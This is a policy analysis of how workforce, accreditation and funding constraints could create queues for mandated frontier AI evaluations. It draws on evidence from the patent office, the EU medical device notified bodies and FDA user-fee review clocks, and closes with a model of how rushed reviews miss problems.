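GAO reported in 2007 that USPTO lost about one examiner for every two it hired, even though it could pay examiners over 25% more than comparable federal employees earned. AI evaluation bodies compete for staff with AI companies, so their attrition could well be higher than the patent office's, especially among senior people. But they can also recruit from those companies, and someone who has tested models at OpenAI may need only a few weeks to learn a new employer's methods. A forecast should separate experienced hires from beginners, and count experienced hires as new capacity only if they don't come from another evaluator in the same pool.

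Patent examination changes slowly enough that the quotas GAO studied in 2007 still used assumptions from the 1970s. An examiner who takes five years to become proficient can use those skills for decades. AI evaluators have to keep learning, because new models quickly make old tests too easy. If the 60 evaluators in the example spent a fifth of their time learning new methods, their capacity would fall from 15 evaluations a quarter to 12, leaving no slack even before the mandate. But rapid change also reduces the advantage of experience, so a good recruit might catch up with senior colleagues in much less than four to six years.

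USPTO has more than 8,000 examiners, so it can predict the number of departures fairly well from past rates. If each of METR's 25 technical staff had an independent 7.6% chance of leaving in a year, METR would lose about two on average, but it would have a 14% chance of losing nobody and a 12% chance of losing four or more, which is at least 16% of the team. Colleagues may also leave together, for example to found a company, which makes large losses more likely. A small evaluator therefore needs to plan for a range of outcomes, not just the average, including the loss of the only person who can lead a particular kind of test.

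## Accreditation delays and deadline surges: EU medical devices

In the EU, trained medical device assessors can't certify anything until a member state has designated their organisation as a notified body, whereas a patent office can put examiners to work as soon as it has trained them. After the EU replaced its medical device laws in 2017, designation took nearly three years on average, which left too few assessors for the products that needed certificates. Lawmakers then postponed the certification deadline, and by 2025 some notified bodies were laying off staff for lack of work.

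### Requalifying the notified bodies

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced older laws known as the Directives, partly because of a scandal over breast implants filled with industrial silicone. It set stricter standards for devices and for the organizations that assess them, called notified bodies. Every existing notified body had to apply for a new designation, and every manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk device had to replace its old certificate before it expired. Manufacturers could apply only to bodies that had received their new designation, so delays in designation also delayed certification.

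The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) puts the average time for designation at 1,041 days, or about 34 months. An official guide from 2017 had implied about 20 months, according to Citeline's *EU Notified Body Designation Process*. A forecast based on the guide would have had new bodies starting work about 14 months too early.

Of the 51 bodies with an MDR designation in October 2025, 45 had already certified devices under the Directives. The first queue therefore consisted mainly of experienced assessors waiting to be designated under the MDR.

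The two slowest steps came after inspectors had found problems. Checking on site that an applicant had corrected them took a median of 245 days. The national authority then took a median of 197 days to decide, counting from the opinion of a joint team of EU and national experts. Most of the problems concerned the applicants' own procedures and resources, so the applicants were responsible for part of the delay.

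The table shows how slowly the number of designated bodies grew. The figures come from the *Medical Device Survey 2025* by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. The last two columns cover only Team-NB's members, who made up most of the sector in every year.

| End of year | Bodies designated under the MDR | Applications received so far | Certificates issued so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
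| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Designation has become faster, and the latest body to qualify took 745 days. Little's law gives a rough check on that figure. In October 2025, 12 applications were pending, and the number of bodies had grown by about five a year since 2022. Dividing the pending applications by that growth rate gives a wait of 27 months, or about 820 days. But only two bodies joined in 2025, and at that rate the wait would be six years. With so few cases, a forecaster should use a range of waiting times.

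A mandate that accepted only accredited AI evaluators could start with the same problem. When it took effect, only evaluators who were already accredited could do the work, however many other trained people there were. Lawmakers could avoid this by having evaluators accredited before the mandate takes effect or by letting experienced ones work provisionally while they wait for accreditation.

### The 2023 extension

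*Experts* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that 25,034 certificates issued under the main Directives were still valid in April 2022. By then, notified bodies had issued only 1,069 certificates under the MDR. The last of the old certificates were due to expire in May 2024, and manufacturers without a new one would have had to stop selling their devices.

In March 2023 the EU extended the transition to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. According to the Commission's evaluation, the two dates were meant to spread out the work of notified bodies and prevent device shortages. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply for an MDR certificate by 26 May 2024, the date by which it would previously have needed to hold one, and sign a contract with a notified body by 26 September 2024.

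The Austrian National Public Health Institute has surveyed all notified bodies for the Commission since 2023. The next table is based on its *Survey results of the 20th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026), which has data up to February 2026.

| Period | Increase in applications | Increase in certificates |
|---|---|---|
| June to October 2023 | 4,669 | 1,700 |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | 2,578 | 1,379 |
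| February to June 2024 | 5,563 | 1,922 |
| June to October 2024 | 2,050 | 1,597 |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | 452 | 1,680 |
| February to June 2025 | 4,431 | 2,654 |
| June to October 2025 | 187 | 2,676 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | −209 | 503 |

Applications increased most in the four months around the filing deadline and had nearly stopped eight months later. Contracts followed a similar pattern, increasing by 2,366 in the four months around the September deadline and by 747 in the next four.

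The increase of 4,431 in early 2025 may not be a second surge. The institute also sends notified bodies a shorter questionnaire, which shows an increase of only 845 for the same months. The two questionnaires gave similar figures for the 2024 surge, 5,563 and 5,793. The figure in the last row is negative because a few bodies changed how they count.

Applications surged but certificates did not, because many manufacturers applied, signed a contract and then held back the technical files that assessors needed. Graeme Tunbridge of BSI, a large notified body, told Al-Faruque in 2024 that manufacturers were delaying their files until much closer to the new deadlines. Sabina Hoekstra-van den Bosch of TÜV SÜD, another notified body, said that notified bodies were receiving fewer submissions than they had expected and planned for.

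This continued through 2025. In the institute's *Survey results of the 19th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026), 48 of 52 bodies reported in December that manufacturers were asking to submit files late, and 20 of them said this affected more than half of their files.

Manufacturers had good reasons to wait. Their old certificates remained valid if they met the conditions, and an MDR assessment is expensive. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed simplifying the rules, so a manufacturer that waited might face a lighter assessment. Team-NB (2026) expects submissions to keep falling until lawmakers vote on the changes.

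Companies may never submit some of the missing files. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites a study for the Commission which found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges because of the complexity of the rules. A forecaster who assumed that every old certificate would need a replacement would therefore overestimate the remaining work. But when a company withdraws a product to avoid an assessment, that is still a drawback of the rules, even though the product never adds to the backlog.

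### Estimating the wait with Little's law

By February 2026, notified bodies had received 32,898 applications under the MDR and issued 18,010 certificates, a difference of 14,888. The number of certificates had increased by 5,833 in the previous year. Dividing the difference by that yearly increase gives a wait of about 31 months.

The estimated wait is much shorter if it is based on signed contracts. Manufacturers and notified bodies had signed 20,698 contracts, 2,688 more than the number of certificates. At the same rate, notified bodies would clear that difference in 5.5 months.

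Notified bodies' own estimates fall between the two. Some certificates cover only a manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing and making devices. For these, 62% of bodies reported 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate, and another 30% reported 6 to 12 months. Certificates that also cover a particular product take longer, with 41% of bodies reporting more than 18 months.

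Little's law isn't at fault here, because these calculations mix applications, contracts and certificates. Several features of the data push the results in different directions:

- *Changes to existing certificates.* The applications include 9,724 requests to change a certificate that a manufacturer already held. Removing them cuts the apparent backlog to 5,164 and the wait to about 11 months. But only about half of the certificates are first-time ones, and some of the others probably result from such changes, so 11 months is likely to be too short.
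- *Several certificates for one application.* A manufacturer may receive one certificate for its quality system and others for particular products. Each extra certificate cancels out an application or contract that is still open.
- *Closed cases.* Applications that a notified body refused or a manufacturer withdrew remain in the total. A manufacturer that moves to another notified body may appear twice.
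- *Recounts.* Some bodies changed their counting methods during the survey. The number of contracts fell by 1,093 between December 2025 and February 2026 because one body did so. With December's figures and the same yearly rate, the 5.5 months would have been about 9.5.

Using only first-time cases does not solve the first problem. If we leave out requests for changes and subtract only first-time certificates, 13,510 cases appear to be open. The number of first-time certificates grew by 2,352 in the year, so the wait comes to 69 months, which is longer than the MDR has applied. The wait looks this long partly because another recount cut the number of first-time certificates by more than 1,000 in late 2025, which made the yearly rate look too low.

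The count of requests for changes is also unreliable. In the institute's surveys, it rose by 3,481 between June 2025 and February 2026, while the total that includes it fell by 22. The number of new applications can't be negative, so some bodies must have reclassified old applications.

Running the calculation backwards is more useful. If the typical wait is 15.5 months, the middle of the most common range, and bodies issue 5,833 certificates a year, about 7,500 cases should be open, which is about half of the 14,888 in the first calculation. The rest could be changes, closed cases and double counting, or applications from manufacturers who haven't sent their files yet. Those applications matter most to a planner because they are future work.

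The reported times may also understate how long these manufacturers will wait, because they cover only certificates that have already been issued. As with patents, old cases raise the average only once they are finished.

An AI regulator could avoid most of this confusion by giving each evaluation a single reference number and recording when the developer applied and when the evaluators had everything they needed, as well as when the evaluation started and finished. In December 2025, only 17 of the 53 notified bodies had a system that could provide data on certification times.

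### Whether notified bodies lacked capacity

Designated bodies probably lacked the capacity to meet demand in 2022. The Commission's evaluation concludes that there were too few of them in the first years. In October 2022, bodies gave insufficient resources as the reason for 61 of 232 refusals (26%), according to the institute's *Survey results of the 16th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026).

By February 2026, the same reason accounted for only 30 of 524, or 6%. But the numbers are supposed to be running totals, which can't fall from 61 to 30 without a recount. The survey also leaves out contacts before a formal application, so if a body with no free staff turned a manufacturer away by telephone, the survey wouldn't record a refusal.

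The actions of notified bodies are better evidence of spare capacity. In December 2025, 48 of 52 were taking new MDR clients. Team-NB reported that its members had been forced to lay off staff, and that the number of in-house assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025 and the number of subcontractors by 21%.

Team-NB represents notified bodies and has an interest in showing that they aren't the cause of delays. The institute's survey covers more bodies and gives a milder picture. It counted the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessment staff in December 2025, almost the same as in June. Over those six months, the bodies' own staff grew by 4%, while contractors fell by 11%. Some bodies were clearly shrinking, but the sector as a whole had only stopped growing.

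Those 4,897 people handle both medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, which fall under a related regulation. Certificates under the two regulations grew by 6,661 in the year to February 2026, so each took at most about 0.7 person-years of work. The true figure is lower, because the same staff also inspect manufacturers who already have certificates, and some had too little to do. A level 1 audit of a frontier AI model would take more work, at one to two person-years by the earlier estimate.

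If capacity was sufficient by 2025, certificates must still have taken more than a year for other reasons. One is that many files arrive incomplete, and a body can't begin its review until the file is complete. In February 2026, 38 of 52 bodies said that no more than half of submissions arrived complete, and 15 of those 38 said that fewer than a quarter did.

Submissions have become more complete since 2021, when more than half of Team-NB's members said that fewer than a quarter were complete. Notified bodies partly blame manufacturers for those that are still incomplete, but in the Commission's consultations manufacturers objected that the requirements were unclear and that notified bodies interpreted them differently. Some information may be missing because nobody clearly told the manufacturer what to send.

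Manufacturers also account for much of the time after the contract is signed. In June 2025, 46 notified bodies estimated that a case spent an average of 44% of its time with the notified body and 56% with the manufacturer, who was revising documents. Individual estimates of the notified body's share ranged from 20% to 90%. At the average split, a certificate that takes 15.5 months would spend just under 7 months with the notified body. Doubling the number of assessors could not remove the other 8 or 9 months. Manufacturers, however, might estimate the split differently.

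Capacity can also be short in one speciality even when it is plentiful overall. The most common reason for refusal in February 2026, given in 156 of the 524 cases, was that the device fell outside the scope of the body's designation. Many of these manufacturers may have picked the wrong body, but the Commission found that few bodies cover some highly complex devices, such as powered implants. Hoekstra-van den Bosch also said that scarce expertise could lengthen waits in certain areas.

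A body with idle staff can't quickly move into such an area because it has to repeat the whole designation process to extend its scope. Only three of nine such requests had succeeded by the time of the Commission's evaluation. Totals such as 52 bodies or 4,897 staff therefore don't show the shortages that matter to particular manufacturers.

### How a quiet period can create the next queue

Notified bodies fear another rush before the 2027 and 2028 deadlines. In December 2025, 22 of 52 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving their devices to the MDR, and none said that all their clients had.

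Spare capacity now doesn't prevent a backlog later. Suppose assessors can review 100 files a month, and 2,400 files are due over two years. If manufacturers send 100 a month, the assessors finish on time. If manufacturers instead send half the files over the first 18 months and half in the last six, a third of the assessors' capacity goes unused in the first period. Then 200 files arrive each month, and by the deadline 600 are waiting. Clearing them takes another six months.

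Now suppose the assessors' employer lays off the idle third. The remaining staff can review 67 files a month, which is exactly enough until the rush begins. By the deadline, 800 files are waiting, and they take a year to clear. The employer can't reverse the layoffs in time, because training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, according to Team-NB, and the rush lasts only six.

The example had enough capacity for the total workload, so the backlog came entirely from the timing. The MDR extension encouraged such timing by requiring manufacturers to apply early but not to submit complete files early. Lawmakers could spread the work by setting staggered dates for complete files. They could also pay evaluators to stay available when there is little work.

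New time limits will test how much of the delay notified bodies can control. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) will give a body 30 days from receiving a complete application to sign a contract. The body will then have 120 days to audit the quality system, 90 days to check a product and 20 days to decide on certification. Under the main procedure the audit and the product check run at the same time, so the limits allow 140 days (4.6 months) from contract to certificate.

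If notified bodies now account for 44% of a process that lasts 13 to 18 months, they take 5.7 to 7.9 months and will have to cut this by a fifth to two-fifths to meet the limits. The limits exclude time that manufacturers spend answering questions. A notified body may stop the clock up to four times during the audit and four times during the product check, and the regulation sets no maximum length for these pauses. A notified body could therefore meet every limit and still take more than a year to issue a certificate.

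The limits also come late for the MDR transition. They apply only to contracts signed on or after 25 February 2027, so the 20,698 contracts in the survey, which cover much of the expected rush, are exempt.

### Designation under the AI Act

The AI Act adds another round of designation. Each member state needs a notifying authority, which sets up the procedure and then designates notified bodies to assess high-risk AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A delay at the authority therefore delays the notified bodies and, in turn, the products they assess.

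According to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*, Team-NB warned the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage of notified bodies would jeopardise enforcement and delay product launches. It also argued that needlessly detailed qualification rules would force notified bodies to employ many more specialists.

After lawmakers moved the product duties to August 2028, Team-NB argued that the extra year was not enough. Designation can begin only once the EU and member states have adopted implementing rules, which Team-NB thought might happen in early 2027. On that timetable, member states will have designated no medical device bodies under the AI Act by the end of 2026. Planners can check this prediction in NANDO, the Commission's public register of notified bodies, and use it to count the bodies in other sectors.

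If designation began on 1 February 2027, 548 days would remain before the duties apply. A body that took 745 days, like the latest one designated under the MDR, would qualify in February 2029, and one that took the MDR average of 1,041 days in December 2029. Either body would then have to assess the products.

Designation under the AI Act could well be faster, because many applicants will have been through the MDR process recently and national authorities already know them. The interim permission for bodies designated under product laws may also fill part of the gap, if it lasts long enough.

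Team-NB has something to gain from warning about designation delays, since it wants existing designations to count and has asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for higher costs. But the European Commission has reported such delays too.

There are fairly few medical AI products so far. In 2025, Team-NB's members received 86 applications for AI devices under the MDR, about half as many as the year before, and 19 for in vitro diagnostics. A few designated bodies might cope with that many applications if they were spread evenly, but the same number could overwhelm those bodies if most manufacturers put off applying until 2028, as device makers put off applying before earlier deadlines.

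### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, includes a provision meant to prevent such a shortage. The Act sets security requirements for products with digital components, and a notified body must assess some of these products. Article 35, reproduced in Prighter's *Notification of conformity assessment bodies*, requires member states to "strive to ensure" that the EU has enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, "in order to avoid bottlenecks and hindrances to market entry". The Act's main duties start to apply a year later.

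Setting a date for capacity before the date for compliance is sensible, and a frontier AI mandate could copy it. But a duty to "strive" is weak, and the article doesn't specify how many bodies would be enough. The number of bodies can also be a poor measure of capacity. Of the 41 notified bodies in Team-NB's device survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, while the median was 68. A better target would be the number of assessments of each type that the designated bodies can complete in a year.

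A year's notice may also be too short. If a member state found a shortage in December 2026, its existing notified bodies could perhaps train more assessors before the duties apply. But a new notified body would not be ready in time if its designation took as long as the fastest recent ones under the MDR.

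## User fees and review clocks: the FDA

The EU's time limits for notified bodies take effect in 2027, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold, has worked to deadlines since the 1990s. Drug companies pay fees that fund most of the reviewing staff, and in return the agency promises to decide a set share of applications within a set time.

### The bargain of 1992

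According to Olson of Yale University, slow drug approval had been a policy problem since the mid-1970s, partly because officials feared approving a drug that would later cause a tragedy. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) to speed up approvals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the FDA could spend the user fees only on reviewing drug applications, and the fees had to add to what the agency already spent on reviews.

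Without the second condition, Congress could have cut its funding of the FDA by a dollar for every dollar of fees, leaving the number of reviewers unchanged. A similar rule still applies. According to the FDA's financial report for fiscal 2025, the agency may collect and spend fees only if its ordinary budget at least matches the 1997 level, after an adjustment.

Congress renews the Act every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate new goals. The fee for an application that needs clinical data is about $4.6 million in fiscal 2027, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Companies also pay a yearly fee on certain approved products, which was $442,213 in fiscal 2026.

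The yearly fees keep the FDA's income steady. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets a revenue target of $1.56 billion, with 20% from application fees and 80% from yearly product fees. The number of fee-paying applications varies, from the equivalent of 82 full applications in 2015 to 45 in 2022. If applications fell a quarter short of the forecast, income would fall by about 5%. With the same shortfall, an AI evaluator funded only by a fee for each evaluation would lose a quarter of its income and might have to lay off people it needed the next year.

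### How the clock works

FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the current deadlines. The agency aims to decide 90% of each type of application within the time shown. Priority review is a faster track, mainly for drugs that may significantly improve treatment of a serious condition.

| Type of application | Standard | Priority | Clock starts |
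|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with a new active ingredient, or new biological product | 10 months | 6 months | 60 days after the FDA receives it |
| Other new drug application | 10 months | 6 months | On receipt |
| Resubmission with minor changes | 2 months | 2 months | On receipt |
| Resubmission with larger changes | 6 months | 6 months | On receipt |

For the novel products in the first row, the FDA spends the first 60 days checking that the application is complete, so a company waits 12 months from submission under standard review, or 8 under priority review. The FDA can refuse to accept an incomplete application, and it strongly encourages companies to meet its reviewers at least two months before submitting to agree on what a complete application must contain. These meetings also give the FDA advance notice of its workload.

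Once the clock has started, the FDA can extend the deadline only in limited circumstances. It may add three months if the company submits a major amendment, such as a new clinical study report, or if the FDA needs to inspect a factory that the company failed to list properly. The FDA can grant only one extension for a major amendment in each round of review, and it should normally do so only if the new material could lead to approval in that round. These conditions are much stricter than the EU's new rules for stopping the clock.

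The FDA meets its goal if it sends a decision on time, even if that decision is a refusal. The agency must complete its review and, if it doesn't approve the product, list the specific deficiencies. According to FDA data, about 30% of first decisions on original applications in recent years were refusals. If a company receives a refusal 12 months after submitting a novel drug, spends six months fixing the problems and waits another six for the second decision, the process takes two years even though the FDA met both deadlines.

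Resubmissions also add to the workload. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 157 original applications and 56 resubmissions, about one for every three originals, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*.

Approval times stay close to the deadlines. The median in fiscal 2025 was 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 for standard ones, equal to the total times allowed for novel products. The standard median rose to 15.0 months in fiscal 2023, partly because many applications that year had three-month extensions. A planner can learn little from these medians about whether the agency has enough staff, because reviewers work towards the deadline whether they are busy or not.

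### Did the fees make reviews faster?

Reviews became faster after 1992. Olson reports a 50% increase in speed, which would turn a 24-month review into a 16-month one. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that approval times had fallen for priority and standard drugs. Approval times for biological products fluctuated rather than falling steadily.

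Comparing the years before and after the Act can't show which part of it worked, because the fees, extra staff and deadlines arrived together and other changes at the FDA could have helped too. Researchers from the University of Michigan and Harvard tried to separate these causes in a 2003 study in *Health Affairs* and concluded that the fee programme itself had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003).

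That result need not contradict GAO's finding. HBW Insight's *Rx Withdrawals* reports that the same study found approval times depended on how much money the FDA had, whatever its source. If so, fees speed up reviews by paying for reviewers, and taxpayers' money would do the same. Fees may still be more practical if lawmakers won't provide enough public money. But lawmakers writing an AI mandate shouldn't expect a fee to shorten queues if the evaluation body can't use the income to add trained staff.

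GAO found that the user-fee programme had contributed to heavier workloads, higher attrition and less training for reviewers, and had reduced the share of funds available for the FDA's other activities.

### Generic drugs

Generic drugs stayed outside the fee programme for 20 years. When Congress extended fees to them in 2012, about 2,900 applications were already waiting. Companies paid a one-off fee for each of these. The FDA promised a first decision on 90% of them by September 2017 and met that target early.

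The FDA set a separate fee and deadline for its backlog of generic drug applications, which helped it clear old cases without treating them as part of normal demand. But many first decisions were requests for corrections, so an application could leave the official backlog and still be years from approval. The same could happen with AI models if a regulator counted an evaluation as finished once the developer had received a list of problems.

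Generic approvals are still slow in many cases, even though the FDA (2025) puts base revenue from the fees at about $639 million for fiscal 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the median approval time was 20.3 months and the mean was 32.8 months, according to Pharma Now's *FDA Generic Drug Review Times Drop as First-Cycle Approvals Climb* (2026). The mean is so much higher because some applications take far longer than the typical one. Both figures had fallen since the previous quarter, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

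### How a workload forecast changes the fee

The FDA adjusts its yearly fee target when it expects the workload to change. This capacity planning adjustment has four steps:

1. Statistical models forecast the volume of each type of work for the coming year, such as new applications, meetings and changes to approved products.
2. The FDA uses its employees' time records to convert those volumes into the number of full-time staff needed, and compares the result with the staff it has.
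3. Managers check whether the agency could actually use extra money that year and whether it needs the money for more review capacity. They change the staff figure if necessary.
4. The FDA multiplies the remaining staff figure by the full cost of an employee and adds the result to the fee target.

For one type of work, the second step is roughly:

staff needed = forecast cases × hours per case ÷ hours per full-time employee

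In autumn 2024 the FDA's main drug centre forecast 127 original applications for fiscal 2026, up from 115 in fiscal 2024. The agency's performance report gives an average of 7,849 staff hours to review a novel drug or biological product and 2,922 hours for other new drug applications. If all 12 extra applications were for novel products, reviewing them would take about 94,000 hours, equivalent to 45 full-time staff at 2,080 paid hours a year. Adding those staff at the FDA's average cost of $236,465 each would raise the fee target by $10.7 million, and the fee for a full application by about $32,000, or 0.7%.

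If all 12 were for other drugs, the FDA would need only 17 more staff and $4 million. The mix of cases can therefore matter as much as their number. Reviewing a novel drug takes about 3.8 person-years, slightly more than the lower estimate for a level 2 AI audit.

The FDA forecasts much more than applications because reviewing them is a small part of its work. At these averages, the 157 original applications of fiscal 2025 would need about 400 full-time staff. The two centres that review drugs and biological products devoted the equivalent of about 4,580 full-time staff to the fee programme. Their other work included overseeing clinical trials, meeting companies, monitoring safety and running the agency. An AI evaluation body would probably need proportionally fewer people for such work, but a staffing plan based only on finished evaluations would leave it out.

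The adjustment for fiscal 2026 was zero because the FDA concluded that the income it already expected could pay for any increase in staff. The agency had already overruled its formula every time but once by late 2022, according to *US FDA User Fee Staffing*, a report by the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet. The agency still regarded the ideal number of staff as largely unattainable. Even with accurate workload forecasts, more money could not have made up for the people it couldn't hire.

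The process is also too slow to deal with a sudden surge. The FDA made its forecasts a year before fiscal 2026 began, and anyone it then hired would still have needed training. Unlike the patent office in 2009, the FDA has some protection against a fall in income. It must raise fees if its reserve drops below 10 weeks of spending, and lower them if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks.

### Outside reviewers for lower-risk devices

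Congress has also let the FDA use outside reviewers for some medical devices. Manufacturers of many lower- and medium-risk devices must file a 510(k) submission before selling them, which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers of eligible devices have been able to pay an accredited organisation to review the submission. The organisation sends a recommendation to the FDA, which is meant to make the final decision within 30 days.

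Only a small minority of submissions take this route. One weakness was that FDA staff often repeated the outside reviewers' work, so the agency promised in its 2017 fee agreement with device makers to work towards ending routine re-review.

Repeating outside reviews reduces the time they save the FDA. Suppose the FDA receives 100 submissions and would need 10 staff days for each. Outside reviewers take 20 of them, which should save 200 days. If FDA staff spend two days checking each recommendation and then repeat six of the reviews in full, they use 100 of those days. The programme then reduces the FDA's workload by 10% instead of 20%, even though the outside reviewers have done 20 full reviews. If those reviewers were scarce experts who could have worked for the FDA instead, the country would have lost review capacity overall.

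An AI regulator that planned to accredit private evaluators should therefore estimate how many developers would use them, how long its own staff would take to check each recommendation and how often staff would redo the review. The FDA's device records could provide starting values for all three. Staff would probably redo reviews more often for AI at first, because evaluators don't yet agree on standard methods.

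### Performance after the 2025 staff cuts

Fee funding did not protect the FDA from the federal hiring freeze of 2025. The agency had planned to fill 44 new fee-funded positions that year but filled 17. It collected $98 million more in fees than it spent, but it could not advertise jobs to outside candidates. It also lost more staff than usual, partly through layoffs.

The number of full-time equivalents at the two review centres did not reveal the problem, since it rose by about 1% from fiscal 2024 to 2025. That count may include people who left partway through the year and others who moved over from different work. Departures of experienced reviewers would be a better early warning.

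The FDA largely met its deadlines for major applications. The results in the next table run to 30 September 2025 and exclude open cases that were not yet late.

| Task, fiscal 2025 | Goal | Done on time |
|---|---|---|
| Novel drugs and biological products, priority | 90% | 18 of 18 |
| Novel drugs and biological products, standard | 90% | 4 of 4 |
| Other new drugs, priority | 90% | 6 of 7 |
| Resubmitted requests for new uses of approved drugs | 90% | 5 of 6 |
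| Replies to companies whose trials the FDA had halted | 90% | 197 of 222 |
| Scheduling Type B meetings, which include those held before an application | 90% | 699 of 838 |

The FDA was missing two of its ten review goals, each because of a single late case. Most standard applications for novel products were still open, so the four finished ones are a poor guide to the year's final result. The meeting figures cover far more cases and fall clearly below the goal. The FDA blames some of its missed goals on the loss of staff, but it had problems with meetings before the cuts. For fiscal 2024 it met all ten review goals but only 25 of 32 procedural goals, and it reports that meeting performance has since improved.

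When an agency has firm deadlines for some tasks, a staff shortage is likely to delay other tasks first. Much of the FDA's work, including monitoring drugs already on sale, has no deadline in the agreement, so the agency's performance report wouldn't show delays there. An AI evaluation body might similarly finish its pre-release tests on time but fall behind on incidents or on models already in use. A forecast should include those tasks even if they have no legal deadline.

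Outside assessments of the FDA's performance in 2025 vary. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets found a sharp rise in missed dates and refusals in the third quarter, when the approval rate fell to 73% from an average of about 87%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). But Silverman and Pham (2026), in *It's About Time*, report that the FDA met nearly all its goals for novel products over the year. These findings can both be true, because a good year can include one bad quarter and a refusal sent on time doesn't count as a missed goal. On-time figures don't measure whether reviewers cut corners near a deadline.

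The current fee agreement expires on 30 September 2027, as do those for the FDA's three other fee programmes for human medical products (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026, *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters*). In August 2026 the FDA published a draft of the next drug agreement, which would run until 2032. The draft keeps the same review goals (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). It would add a three-month extension for companies fixing problems found in a factory inspection, and an outside study of avoidable refusals and missed dates (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*).

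Congress still has to pass a law before the FDA can collect drug fees after September 2027. Fees covered about 77% of the drug review programme's cost in fiscal 2025, and the $414 million the agency carried forward equals less than four months of that spending. A fee-funded AI evaluator would face a similar risk of losing funding whenever its legal authority to collect fees came up for renewal.

### Paying for AI evaluation

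Fees on AI developers could raise enough money for the workloads estimated earlier. At $300,000 a person-year, the low case of 32 person-years would cost about $10 million a year and the high case of 220 about $66 million. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which it estimates at $10–50 million per company. Five companies paying $10 million each would cover the low case five times over and about three-quarters of the high case.

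That estimate may be somewhat generous, because it appears to use the companies' total capital spending, some of which is unrelated to general-purpose AI. But the cost would be small even at several times the proposed rate. Drug companies spend a larger share. The *FDA User Fee Issue Brief* from ASPE, the US health department's policy office, estimates that user fees make up 0.5–2% of the cost of developing a new drug, complex device or preventive vaccine.

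The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Assigning auditors centrally could shorten waits, because the auditors would share one queue.

Opt-in fees would make capacity harder to plan, because a company could stop paying after a poor result or a bad year. If there were only five large contributors, losing one could remove a fifth of the income. A mandatory fee would be steadier, especially if most of it were a yearly charge like the FDA's product fee. It should start well before mandatory evaluations, so that the evaluation body can pay recruits while they train.

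The main objection to industry funding is that evaluators may go easy on the companies that pay them. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that PDUFA brought private influence into drug approval and diverted money from safety monitoring. It cites the group's 1998 survey, in which FDA physicians identified 27 recently approved drugs that they had opposed. The survey shows disagreement inside the agency, but without similar figures from before 1992 it can't show that fees caused it. Koivula and Tlaie take their warning from accounting, where Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud.

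Andersen could have lost a valuable client by reporting what it saw. Koivula and Tlaie would remove that pressure by having the fund choose and pay the assessors, and by rotating assessors who work with a single company. But each new team must learn the developer's systems and negotiate access again. The FDA's fees also differ from Andersen's. A company can't take its application to a rival agency, and the law sets the revenue target, so approving one more drug doesn't increase it. The *Health Affairs* researchers also found no sign that the fees led the FDA to favour large companies, though this doesn't rule out leniency towards the industry as a whole.

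Drug makers can influence the FDA because they help negotiate what it promises in return for their fees, and they have a strong interest in speed. AI developers would have the same interest, and far fewer of them would share the cost. Lawmakers could reduce the developers' influence by making the fee compulsory and letting the regulator set the depth and deadlines of evaluations. Evaluators would still depend on their funders, and donors can lose interest and governments can freeze hiring. But a pooled fund could at least pay for the computing that some evaluators now get free from developers.

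## What happens to review quality when time is short

The queueing formulas assume that each evaluation takes a fixed amount of work. But reviewers under pressure can do less work on each case, which hides the backlog and makes mistakes more likely. Waiting times alone can therefore be misleading.

### A model of rushed evaluations

Two lines are enough to show the trade-off:

time per case = available staff time / number of cases

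chance of missing a problem = 0.1^f

Here f is the time per case as a fraction of a full evaluation. A full evaluation misses 10% of serious problems, half an evaluation misses 32%, and skipping the evaluation misses all of them. Both the 10% and the shape of the curve are assumptions. With this shape, each extra day of evaluation finds fewer new problems than the day before.

The table applies this to five teams that can each finish one full evaluation a month. One model in five has a serious problem.

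| Models due each month | Backlog after a year if every model gets full time | Time per model if none waits | Chance of missing a problem | Serious problems missed in a year if none waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 83% | 15% | 2.1 |
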